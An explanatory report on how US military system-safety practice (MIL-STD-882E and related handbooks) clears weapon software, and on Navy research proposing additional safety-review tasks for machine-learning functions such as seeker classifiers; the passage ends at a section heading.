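# US Defense System Safety Guidance for Machine Learning

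## How US weapon software is cleared as safe, and where trained software does not fit

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding the hazards in a system, reducing them, and getting an authorized official to accept the risk that remains. US military programs have worked this way since at least 1969, when the Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882, its standard practice for system safety. As software took over jobs such as arming fuzes and flying aircraft, the department added rules for it. When it wrote them, the department took for granted that engineers decide what the code should do, then write code that does it and that another engineer can read and check.

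A machine-learning component gets its behavior from training on data instead of from written rules. One example is an image classifier in a missile's seeker. Nobody writes the rule it uses to tell a tank from a bus, and nobody can find that rule by reading its code. Since about 2020, Navy, Army and Air Force safety offices, joint and NATO bodies, and professional societies have tried to extend the older practice for clearing weapon software to cover such components. Understanding their changes requires knowing that older practice.

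The vocabulary comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which practitioners call MIL-STD-882E. (Some sources from late 2025 on use the name Department of War.) A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. For example, a fuze that a stray radio signal could arm is a hazard, and a resulting explosion on a ship's deck would be a mishap. Risk combines a mishap's severity and likelihood, and has four levels: High, Serious, Medium and Low.

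Before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an official of the right rank must accept the risk. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the units that will use the system must also formally concur. Clearance therefore means that a named official has reviewed the remaining danger and signed for it, not that the weapon is harmless.

### The documents and the people behind them

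MIL-STD-882E is the top-level standard. It covers all military departments and defense agencies, and it binds a contractor once a contract cites it. If the contract names no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements apply, but those include the whole software method described below. The Air Force maintains the standard, and its Change 1, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amended it that September. A successor is in draft. The tables here follow the 2012 text.

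A joint workgroup wrote the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010), and the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy office responsible for weapon and explosives safety, published it. The handbook is guidance, but MIL-STD-882E refers readers to it and to AOP-52, NATO's publication on munition software, for how to analyze software. It divides software safety into two overlapping processes. In one, engineers build and test each safety-significant function (a function whose failure or wrong behavior could contribute to a mishap) as carefully as the stakes require. In the other, they start from the mishaps and trace how software could help cause them. A function can pass the first check and still fail the second, for example when a faulty sensor feeds bad data to correct code.

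*Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide* (Smith, 2017) put the Handbook at 344 pages and reported that programs new to software safety had trouble extracting usable methods from it. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities therefore wrote the third document, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), or the Implementation Guide. It breaks the work into thirteen process tasks and ends with a long table of activities, listing who is responsible for each and the levels at which it applies. The first version appeared in June 2016. Revision B, of March 2018, followed a review by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that the Navy had started, and its main change was a rewritten section on analyzing code.

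The software safety authorities are a cross-service group whose members comment on the guide each year. Weapon safety staff from the services meet separately in the Joint Weapon Safety Working Group, which is chartered under a Department of Defense instruction. The department says on its system safety website that it is imperative to develop system safety further as autonomous systems and artificial intelligence arrive.

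The panels with the most direct control over a weapon are the safety review boards, which examine its safety evidence before it is tested or fielded. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) lists the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board. When services share a weapon, the boards review it together and issue one set of findings, under the department's *DoDM 5000.69* (2014). Each service also has a safety center, which investigates mishaps, keeps the records and manages safety policy. An Air Force rule for urgent needs that cannot wait for normal certification involves both kinds of body. The munitions board's chair signs a memorandum on the hazards, and the Air Force Safety Center decides whether a need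 that nobody has formally validated may use this process.

### From severity to a list of tasks

For hardware, engineers rate a hazard by severity and probability and read the risk level off a matrix. A catastrophic mishap counts as High risk if it is frequent, probable or occasional, as Serious if it is remote, and as Medium if it is improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million. Engineers can't look up such a probability for software, because each program is written for its own application and has no history of failures to count, and because code does not wear out. MIL-STD-882E therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hazard.

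The work starts with a functional hazard analysis. Engineers list everything the system does, including things its parts can do that no specification mentions, and consider how each function could fail. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities give four cases: the function does not happen, it happens incorrectly, it happens out of sequence, or it happens at the wrong time. Engineers rate the severity of each case without giving credit for safeguards, and assign the function the worst rating.

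| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Under $100,000 |

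Any one of these is enough, and a parallel scale covers environmental damage.

The engineers then assign the software control category, which ranks how much the software controls from 1 (most control) to 5. In the matrix, they find the cell where the category's row meets the severity's column. That cell gives the software criticality index, which also runs from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
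|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
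| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything safety-significant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is how much work the program must do before anyone can judge the software's contribution to risk. An index of 1 does not mean that the software is likely to fail. The standard explicitly warns that the matrix is not a risk matrix, although it looks like one.

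| Criticality index | Minimum tasks | Risk level if tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
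| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | Not a safety matter |

The method does not forbid fielding software when the program has left out some of its tasks. If that happens, the safety team records the software's contribution to risk at the level shown in the right-hand column. The program manager must then document a choice either to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk.

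The activity table in the Implementation Guide spells out most of what a phrase such as "analysis of code" involves. At level 1 only, engineers walk through the safety-critical code in detail, inspect it for contributions to faults, follow every safety-related path to make sure it ends where it should and contains no dead code, and verify that every variable and statement in the critical modules has a predefined behavior. They must also reach the most demanding of three measures of code coverage, described below. Other activities start at level 2: keeping critical functions separate from less critical ones, testing with invalid and out-of-range inputs, and checking simulations against real hardware and data.

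### A classifier that steers a munition

A hypothetical guided munition has a trained image classifier in its seeker. In the last seconds of flight, the classifier selects which object in the picture is the target, and the guidance steers toward it. In the nearest published case, also fictional, two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*). A neural network takes over the steering as each robot gets close, and a delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. The Navy's ordnance safety office funded that work because it expected to review real weapons with such functions.

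Severity is easy to assess. The classifier may return no result, return one out of sequence, or return one too late for the fins to correct the path. The worst failure would be labeling a friendly vehicle as the target. That would kill people nobody meant to attack, so the severity is catastrophic.

If nothing can stop the munition once the classifier has chosen, the function belongs in control category 1. Adding a radio link and enough time for an independent mechanism to abort the attack would move the function to category 2. For a catastrophic mishap, the index is 1 in both categories, so the function would still require analysis of the code. For a mishap that is only critical, the same change would move the index from 1 to 2.

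Now the designers add an interlock, a separate, conventionally built device that compares the munition's position with an approved area and blocks arming outside it. The classifier can still select an object, but its selection alone no longer sets off the warhead. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities define the "control entity" that completes a command as a human, software logic or logic in firmware, so an interlock can qualify. The function may now fall into category 3, which would give it index 2.

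Category 3 calls for redundant, independent safeguards against each hazardous condition, so a check that covers only one hazard may not be enough. A position check stops a munition that strays out of its area, but it does not stop a classifier from picking an ambulance inside the area. For that hazard, the designers need another check that does not depend on the same classifier, perhaps a different kind of sensor or an operator who confirms the target. Under the Implementation Guide, analysts test such designs by setting the software's probability of failure to one in the fault tree, the diagram of how failures combine into a mishap. They assume that the software fails and check what else would prevent the mishap. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend category 3 as the goal for any software with a catastrophic hazard, but they concede that machine learning makes it harder to reach, since the trained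 function is often the only part of the system that processes the data and makes the decision.

| | Control category 1 or 2 | Control category 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality index | 1 | 2 |
| Analysis of requirements, architecture and design | Yes | Yes |
| In-depth safety-specific testing | Yes | Yes |
| Statement and condition/decision coverage | Yes | Yes |
| Code analysis and the strictest coverage measure | Yes | No |
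| Risk level if the tasks stay undone | High | Serious |
| Who accepted that risk under the 2010 rules | The service's acquisition executive | The program executive officer |

The last row follows the acquisition rules as the Department of Defense handbook stated them in 2010. An acquisition executive heads buying for a whole service, while a program executive officer runs a group of related programs. The interlock thus lowers both the risk level and the rank of the person who must sign by one step. It also shifts work elsewhere, because an item added to control a catastrophic hazard is itself safety-critical. If the interlock runs on software, that software needs its own index, probably a demanding one. But engineers can read that software, which is the main reason to use the interlock.

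Software is labeled a High or Serious risk because of tasks that were not done, regardless of its test record. If nobody could carry out the code analysis for a classifier, it still goes to the acquisition executive as a High risk, even if it has flown a thousand trials without an error.

### Why the tasks do not fit

The software rules cover a network's weights, the numbers set during training, even if a developer classes them as data, because MIL-STD-882E defines software as the combination of computer instructions and computer data. The problem is that the tasks mostly examine the instructions.

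A code reviewer working from the Implementation Guide has to determine whether the programmers coded the intended function correctly, whether the logic is as simple as it can be, and whether the code contains any unintended function. For the classifier, the reviewer can determine all of this about the program that runs the network, which multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. But even if that program is flawless, the reviewer won't know whether the classifier confuses ambulances with trucks, because that depends on the weights. The requirement that every variable in a critical module have a behavior defined in advance is even harder to apply, because a large network has millions of weights and nobody defined a behavior for any of them. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) included among the questions for the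 Navy to answer what code analysis means when even the developer has only a limited understanding of how the network works.

Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, fails in a different way. Statement coverage requires that the tests run every statement at least once. Condition/decision coverage also requires that every true-or-false condition, and every decision built from such conditions, come out both true and false. The strictest of the three, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome by itself. Suppose a weapon fires only if it is armed, is inside its area and has received no abort signal. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are met and the weapon should fire. In each of the other three, a different condition is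 not met and the weapon should not fire. If the programmer forgot to connect the abort signal, the test with an abort signal will expose the mistake.

A typical image classifier contains few decisions of this sort. Every picture passes through much the same multiplications and additions, so a single picture runs nearly all of the statements, whether the answer is right or wrong. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that engineers would probably find it impossible to complete the index 1 tasks for a trained function. The coverage task, however, may be too easy. Testers can finish it in an afternoon and report a score near 100 percent that does not show whether the classifier recognizes an ambulance. The weaker coverage measures still apply at index 2, so an interlock does not remove this problem, although Nagy and Sivapragasam discuss it mainly as a problem of index 1.

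Nagy and Sivapragasam say that testing every possible input instead of examining the code is possible in theory for some designs, but would take too much computing time even for small ones. A grayscale image of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^1024 different forms, a number more than 2,400 digits long, and real seekers use larger images. Testers can therefore only try a sample of inputs, and a sample tends to miss the rare combinations that occur in battle.

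Requirements are, to my mind's nearest equivalent in the standard's own logic, the deeper problem.

Missing requirements matter more than unreadable code. Both processes in the Department of Defense handbook start from written requirements. Engineers following the Implementation Guide trace each safety requirement from the hazard to the design, the code and a test, then back to the hazard. For the classifier, they can write "shall not select an ambulance" and test it with pictures of ambulances, but they cannot trace the requirement through the design and code because no line of either carries it out.

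The system learns what an ambulance looks like at dusk, in rain or half hidden by a wall only from its training pictures. If none of the pictures includes snow, a requirement is missing, and no specification shows the omission. Nagy and colleagues based their proposed working definition of an AI function on this dependence on data. Under their definition, developers build the function from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of a larger population. Someone would have to review the data as carefully as safety engineers now review requirements.

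If a software function has any part in safety and a possible mishap is catastrophic, its requirements need analysis, even with an interlock in place. This analysis is required at software criticality indices 1, 2 and 3 but not at 4, and the catastrophic column of the matrix contains no 4.

At levels 1 to 3, the Implementation Guide calls for complete retesting of any safety-significant function that an update changes. A programmer who fixes one module can usually show which functions the change affects. But retraining can change weights throughout a network, so a team that adds snow pictures to the training data to fix one weakness has little reason to assume that the classifier still handles rain as it did before.

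A classifier's measured error rate is useful evidence, but it is not enough on its own to show that the classifier is safe. There is a reasonable argument for putting that rate into the ordinary risk matrix, since the standard gave up on probability because ordinary software offers no failure rate, and testers can count a classifier's errors. Nagy and colleagues lean toward this view when they compare a trained system to a trained person, who is expected to succeed most of the time. However, showing with 95 percent confidence that errors occur less than once in a million attempts takes about three million independent trials without a single error. The rate also holds only for conditions like those of the test, and an enemy has every reason to create different ones.

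Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote in 2021 that the lack of guidance would prevent certification of systems with machine learning functions. That claim is too strong under MIL-STD-882E, because an official can always accept a High risk, though a review board may well object. Their table of interested parties suggests a more worrying outcome. It lists a program manager who accepts the safety risk under pressure to meet a military requirement, and a warfighter who assumes the system is safe.

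The method allows a program to tailor its task table if the acquiring office approves, and the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities recommend getting the review boards to concur. They prefer that programs change the levels at which a task applies rather than its wording. A program could therefore remove MC/DC from the list for its classifier, with a written justification, but removing it would not supply other evidence in its place. Someone had to write new tasks for trained software to produce that evidence, and the Navy's ordnance safety office was funding a first attempt.

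## The Navy's trial project and its fourteen tasks for machine learning

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity doubted that engineers could adequately analyze a trained function with MIL-STD-882E or DO-178C, the civil aviation standard for aircraft software (Nagy, 2021, *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior during Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). The Activity therefore paid for two years of research led by Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division in China Lake, California. In May 2021, Nagy and Sivapragasam said that no guidance existed on how to analyze the safety of machine learning functions.

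The team began by listing the people and offices with a stake in the problem. It recorded that safety engineers and members of the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board know the function is safety-significant but have no set of tasks for checking it. Most of the list's 25 entries are questions from the ordnance safety office itself, such as how far reviewers could trust a stated performance figure and whether a technique other than machine learning would do the job.

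### The robots and their planner

To work on these questions, the team invented the program in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. The program has no weapon, but the engineers adapted its technology from research under way at several naval commands.

The robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks and walk the rest, following GPS waypoints. Once a robot is within a certain distance of the recipient, a switching function transfers steering to a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. The network looks for the recipient's side profile in color and infrared pictures. It may be raining, the streets are full of people and vehicles, and some passers-by look very much like the recipient. The network also has to steer around thieves. The team treated theft, normally a security problem, as a safety problem so that they could study the network's behavior.

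The robots have to arrive together because the recipient will not wait for a second package. A late robot might give its package to somebody else, which is the catastrophic mishap. A network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) adjusts the robots' speed and direction to keep them synchronized. The robots resemble a pair of guided missiles, and the team even calls the image network a seeker.

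A mission planner chooses the robots and routes, taking account of crime, weather and human factors. First, a classifier selects a suitable statistical model from a library. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, estimates any missing data. The planner then looks for the plan that does best in the worst case and runs an optimization to make the final choice. The classifier sorts inputs with 17 attributes into five classes that follow the stages of the trip: loading the robots, driving, unloading, walking and delivering. The team wrote a simulation that combined these attributes at random to produce 15,000 training samples.

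By May 2021 the team had analyzed the design of every trained function but was still building the system. The worked hazard tables and data measurements cover the planner's classifier. For the hazard tables, Nagy and Sivapragasam used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, to keep readers' attention on the procedure. This left no full example for the harder case, the image network, where an error could mean picking out the wrong person.

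### Which functions need extra work

Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in how the functional hazard analysis identifies safety-significant functions. A wrong delivery is equally severe whether a neural network or a written rule picked the recipient, and engineers judge the software's control over the hazard the same way in both cases, so the criticality index is the same.

This finding is plausible, although one invented system is weak evidence for it. The analysis starts with the consequences of a function's output being wrong, which engineers can work out without knowing how the software produced it. But they have to list the functions correctly, which is harder when a single network does several jobs. The robots' image network recognizes a face, steers, and avoids thieves. An analyst who lists all this as one function could easily overlook a failure that affects only the steering.

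After engineers identify the safety-significant functions, they decide which ones need special treatment. For this decision, the team turned its working definition of an AI function into an "AI Type" score. A function gets one point if developers build it from approximations and another if they build it from a sample. A function with at least one point is an AI Type function.

Ordinary statistics can also earn a point. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) calls a regression line the most basic machine learning algorithm, so fitting a line to a sample of measurements qualifies. (CDRLs, or contract data requirements lists, name the documents that a defense contractor must deliver.) A decision tree that developers write after talking to experts also qualifies, because the experts will have covered only some of the possible inputs. Using a vehicle's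 average speed in place of its actual speeds is an approximation under the first criterion. By the same reasoning, a conventional fire-control program that fits a curve to test firings would count as AI.

There is a case for such a broad test because a regression fitted to unrepresentative data can fail for the same reason as a network trained on such data, and a developer cannot escape the test by avoiding the word "AI". But the score does not distinguish the image network, which nobody can read, from models an engineer can read, such as a regression with its coefficients or a small decision tree with its branches. Functions with one point and two points get the same treatment, so the score works as a yes-or-no test.

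A network could also score zero if its developers trained it on every input it would ever receive, with exact answers, even though its weights would be no easier to read. Nagy responds that developers who know all the inputs and outputs should write ordinary code instead.

### Six recommendations for the hazard analyses

Nagy and Sivapragasam made six recommendations, and the first three add three columns to the functional hazard analysis. Engineers record the AI Type score and name the algorithm. If it is a neural network with three or more layers, they also record whether it has enough training data and, if not, whether anyone considered an older method. They then explain why conventional code would not suffice. Finally, they justify the function's autonomy by documenting whether a person or a conventional device could check its output. If neither could, they must describe the function's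 weaknesses, its expected success rate and the source of its training data.

The other three recommendations concern the subsystem hazard analysis, a more detailed study of how the parts of a system can create hazards. The analysis uses the same basic table as for other software. The team added a "Focus" column to the accompanying list of level-of-rigor tasks and wrote two groups of questions to go with it.

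One group deals with corrupted inputs. Suppose a faulty data link garbles some of the planner's weather reports. Engineers first ask whether the garbled reports would call for additional training. If so, they work out how the makeup and size of the training data would have to change, and whether the new cases should affect the choice of algorithm. They also ask whether anyone can find or simulate enough examples, and how confident they are that the examples resemble real corruption.

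The other group deals with the form of the training data. Some functions take each attribute from a separate source, such as a radar, a data link or a human operator. Others get everything from one source, such as a camera, and some combine the two. The form affects what can go wrong. If a sensor reports a ship moving at 1,000 knots, ordinary software can recognize the value as impossible and leave the field blank. Nagy calls this missing data, and uses "sparse" for data from a sensor that works but has nothing to report, such as a radar with no target in view. In a photograph, a failing sensor may show up only as a blur, which is much harder to filter out. Developers may then have to train the algorithm to rely on less important attributes that are still visible.

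### Putting a person in the loop

Like the interlock on the munition, an operator who can check the output offers a way to avoid code analysis. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, described how to look for such checks. Analysts list each task, note which component performs it, and determine whether a person can observe, predict and direct that component's actions. In the robot system, an operator at a screen can visually confirm the recipient, take manual control, cancel the delivery or abort the operation.

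Nagy and Miller say the visual check reduces the autonomy of the recognition function. They add that other systems may not allow such a check, in which case the program may have to accept the risk. A missile in its last seconds of flight is a likely example. They also say their analysis would not completely solve the problem of evaluating trained components.

In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Naval Postgraduate School computer scientists Kroll and Berzins (2022) doubted that human supervision is as valuable as its advocates assume. They cited a large literature showing that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective. Supervisors come to depend on the automation, tire of its alarms, misread which mode it is in, and lose their skills through lack of practice. Kroll and Berzins considered these problems manageable,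 but only by understanding how they arise in the particular system.

This objection is serious for the Navy proposal. A program gets the shorter task list as soon as reviewers agree that an operator controls the outcome, but it gets the safety benefit only if the operator notices the mistake. Nagy and Miller partly concede this, writing that final approval is meaningless if the operator has no reason to trust how the algorithm performs in real conditions. They do not report how often an operator would catch a wrong recipient with any of their seven screen functions.

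### Fourteen tasks and a plan for the contract

The project had produced fourteen "tips" by May 2021. A year later, Nagy's slides *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (2022) presented them as level-of-rigor tasks. Nine apply at the requirements stage, four at architecture, six at algorithm design, six at algorithm code, and seven at test and evaluation. Many tasks apply at more than one stage because developers set a target at one stage and check it at another.

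| Task | What the program does | Stages | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores the function against the AI Type criteria | Requirements | AI Justification Report |
| 2 | Justifies machine learning over conventional code | Requirements | AI Justification Report |
| 3 | Justifies the function's level of autonomy | Requirements | AI Justification Report |
| 4 | Discusses development practices | Requirements, architecture, test | Best Practices Report |
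| 5 | Compares the emphasis of the training data with mission priorities | Requirements, architecture, code | Measurement Report |
| 6 | Checks how much of the training data contains the main attributes | Requirements, architecture, code | Measurement Report |
| 7 | Discusses how to generate or collect the data | Requirements, architecture, code | Measurement Report |
| 8 | Sets aside random test data before developers use it | Requirements, test | Test and Evaluation Readiness Report |
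| 9 | Sets targets for missing and sparse data, then records actual results | Requirements, design, test | Missing and Sparse Class Tables |
| 10 | Counts which classes the algorithm confuses with which | Design, test | None |
| 11 | Measures how well the algorithm separates classes at different thresholds | Design, code, test | None |
| 12 | Balances fitting the training data against performing well on new data | Design | None |
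| 13 | Fills in the subsystem hazard analysis | Design, code, test | None |
| 14 | Discusses how developers chose and built the algorithm | Design, code, test | None |

The five document types in the last column make up the AI Development Plan, which covers the first nine tasks. Nagy wanted programs to put the plan in the contract so the developer would have to deliver it. He kept it separate from the usual software development plan because such plans have no common structure and earlier attempts to standardize them had failed.

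The plan is most specific about test data. It requires test samples to be picked at random from the prepared data before any developer sees them. If a program has little data from live events, Nagy recommends training the algorithm on simulated data and saving the live data, possibly all of it, for testing. He also suggests recording every access to the data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that resists tampering. A blockchain may be more than a small program needs, but keeping the test samples from developers is sound practice. A developer who has seen them can tune the algorithm to them, and the resulting success rate will be too high.

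Nagy's slides also define five levels of confidence. At the highest level, a program works through the tasks at all five stages. The next level omits the code stage, the one below that also omits design, and the one after that also omits architecture. The lowest level includes only the first four tasks, all at the requirements stage. These levels also run from 1 to 5, but they rank the confidence a program has earned and are separate from the criticality index.

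### The training set alignment test

For example, Task 5, the Training Set Alignment Test, gives a review board evidence of whether the training data emphasize the attributes that matter most on the mission. Nagy illustrates it with the planner's class for loading robots onto trucks.

At the requirements stage, specialists rank the attributes by importance. The most important one gets the highest grade on the scale, the next gets one grade less, and so on. Reviewers check this ranking at the architecture stage. Once the training set exists, developers grade the attributes again, this time by how often each occurs in it. Nagy assigns this step to the code stage because the training data determine the weights of the deployed algorithm. A program that settled for his second-highest confidence level would therefore rank its attributes by importance but never compare that ranking with their frequency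 in the training data.

The developers combine the two sets of grades into a single score using a weighted calculation, which Nagy likens to a matched filter, a method for finding a known pattern in a signal. In the example, all 17 attributes applied and the score was 8.3 out of 10.

The score then feeds into task 6, which uses two ratios for each class:

σ = number of primary attributes ÷ number of all attributes

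δ = number of training samples with primary attributes ÷ number of all training samples

Primary attributes are those the algorithm should normally be able to rely on. If 6 of the 17 attributes were primary, σ would be about 0.35. If 2,100 of a class's 3,000 samples contained them, δ would be 0.7. Developers plot σ and δ on a ten-by-ten grid that the program has already divided into green, yellow and red zones.

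For a class in the green zone, the developer submits the data, the success rates and the alignment score. For a class in the yellow zone, the developer must also argue that the algorithm can handle unexpected events. For a class in the red zone, the developer must add an explanation of how someone or something will supervise the algorithm during such events. In the robot project, two of the planner's classes fell in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the red. Nagy intended safety engineers to submit this material to the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board as objective quality evidence, meaning documented proof that a product meets its requirements.

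This evidence would help a reviewer spot gaps in the data before anyone ran a test, for example if the specialists said that infrared signature mattered most but few of the samples included it. In the robot project, however, the specialists' ranking guided the design of the simulation that produced the data, so a high score shows only that the simulation followed its design. If the specialists had misjudged the mission, the data would have reproduced their mistake and still scored well.

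The grading scale can also let poorly matched training data pass. Under Nagy's procedure, five attributes on a ten-point scale receive the grades 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. If the training data contained the same attributes in exactly the reverse order of importance, the score would still be at least 60 percent, because no grade is below 6. That would exceed the 50 percent minimum that Nagy recommended in 2021. The problem shrinks when a program grades more attributes and so uses more of the scale, but a board would need to know how many attributes went into a score to interpret it.

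The test also equates frequency with importance. This suits a system that mostly operates in normal conditions, such as Nagy's example of a face recognition program trained on too few variations in noses, but it suits a weapon less well, because an ambulance half hidden behind a wall is both rare and important. Nagy acknowledges that the test is harder to apply to images, because somebody has to examine each picture and count its attributes. For the seeker in a guided munition, that could mean labeling features in many thousands of pictures. Even then, the count would not show whether the network had learned to use those features or was relying on something in the background.

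### Questions and pass marks

The 50 percent minimum is the closest thing to a pass mark in the published tasks. In 2021 Nagy recommended that programs accept nothing lower, but in 2022 he wrote less firmly that something above 50 percent, or even 75 percent, might be a reasonable expectation. Each program sets its own boundaries for the color zones. The tables for missing and sparse data use letters as placeholders for each program's own targets and permitted deviations. There is no minimum success rate for recognizing the right person.

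For most of the other tasks, the developer discusses a question and writes down the answer. One question is whether an independent party will review the training, validation and test data, and it is followed by "Why or why not?" A developer could complete this item by answering "no" and giving the schedule as the reason.

MIL-STD-882E gives no numerical pass mark for analyzing requirements or architecture either. A single success rate would hardly suit both a route planner and a missile seeker, and a developer who has to answer in writing may discover a problem early. The questions also improve on the old coverage measures because they direct reviewers to the data. But a board that receives a complete AI Development Plan has much more to read than before and no rule for deciding when the answers are too poor to approve.

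Nagy divided the conditions of battle into facts, assumptions, absent data and surprises. He wrote that developers can prepare an algorithm for the first three, but that it cannot be trusted with surprises because nobody can predict how it will behave on inputs its developers did not anticipate. He therefore asked whether programs would use "guard rails", meaning outside limits on what the algorithm can do. Kroll and Berzins discuss a related technique in which engineers prove that any learned behavior within set bounds is safe. They warn that such proofs rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true.

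The method covers enemy deception in less depth than one would expect for weapons. Nagy did not class attacks on the algorithm as a system safety issue, although he recognized that they reduce confidence in it. Where such attacks are a concern, he asked developers to analyze the trade-off between versatility and security. A phone that learns to recognize its owner in a headband becomes more useful, but each variation it accepts may also make it easier to fool. With a munition, an enemy who can make a truck look like an ambulance, or the reverse, can cause the kind of mishap that the safety review is supposed to prevent.

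### Trials and official status

The published examples all come from the robot project. Neither the 2021 papers nor the 2022 papers and slides report a trial on a real weapon program. The project helped the team find questions that an engineer would have to ask, and they could make deliberate mistakes without hurting anyone. It could not show how much the tasks cost, whether contractors would supply the data, or whether two reviewers would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Above all, nobody has shown that systems have fewer mishaps when the tasks are completed.

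The tasks outlasted the project. In September 2024, *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) presented them alongside a separate method for building safety arguments about machine learning. The presenters, including Nagy, worked at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. They proposed using the two together to help commanders decide whether to employ a trained system, but asked whether weak rigor in development would undermine the safety argument, which was the main difficulty. The tasks were also included in joint guidance.

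The fourteen tasks were not Navy policy. The 2021 and 2022 papers carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's own, and Nagy and Sivapragasam offered their work as recommendations for the ordnance safety office to consider. In 2022 Nagy wrote that there was still no "official" guidance on how developers should judge the quality and quantity of training data. The Naval Postgraduate School was meanwhile studying the same gap for Nagy's center. Berzins (2021) stated in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* that the Navy needed guidance for estimating the likelihood of unwanted events and making decisions about risk.

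It is uncertain whether the Navy has since issued binding rules. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity has no readily found public instruction adopting the fourteen tasks, though it could have issued one with restricted distribution. It is also unclear whether the Naval Safety Command, which oversees safety policy across the service, has issued its own requirements for machine learning. Until such a document is found, the tasks are best treated as advice that a program manager may write into a contract or ignore.

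Nagy and Miller had suggested firmer steps. They wanted the ordnance safety office to consider refusing certification requests that lacked an interdependence analysis, and to re-examine any change to a weapon's training data. They also advised against updating training data on deployed platforms. In their example, a ship with a poor connection downloads new data for a weapon on board, the transfer is interrupted several times, and the crew wrongly believes that the file is complete. The weapon might then malfunction in ways that nobody aboard could check. Nagy and Miller expected that there would eventually be more updates than the office could review, and recommended that other Navy or joint organizations start work on new procedures.

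In 2026 the services still had no common standard, at least for testing and acquisition. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reported that each service's test authority set its own threshold for sufficient evidence. No joint standard governed the acceptable level of risk or the format of the argument, so a model certified by one service was not presumed safe in another.

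## The 2021 safety guide for unmanned systems

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) applies to unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air, whatever technology they use. A joint group finished it while the Navy team was working out how to examine a trained function. The guide mostly puts limits around the function rather than dealing with its internal workings.

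The 2021 guide updates the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The services had begun putting weapons on unmanned vehicles, and nobody had written safety precepts for them. Specialists from the four services, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, industry and universities formed six working groups and wrote 30 precepts. A review of more than 115 policy and guidance documents then found no department or service policy covering 12 of them. One of the 12 was that an unmanned system should obey only valid commands from someone authorized to give them.

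In *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a Navy and Army briefing, Demmick and Fornoff (2018) described the update as already done. They said it filled critical gaps in artificial intelligence, autonomy, and verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need). But the published edition is dated August 2021, and officials signed it that November. The drafters added material in the meantime, since the guide applies ethical principles for AI that the department adopted only in February 2020.

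The offices for research and engineering and for acquisition and sustainment issued the guide jointly, using a team of safety, software, hardware and test specialists from the military departments. The Department of Defense then announced it on January 25 in *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), saying the guide was meant to better support the services' safety reviews and safe design. In the announcement, Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said that safety and test techniques would also have to advance.

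### Precepts and their tables

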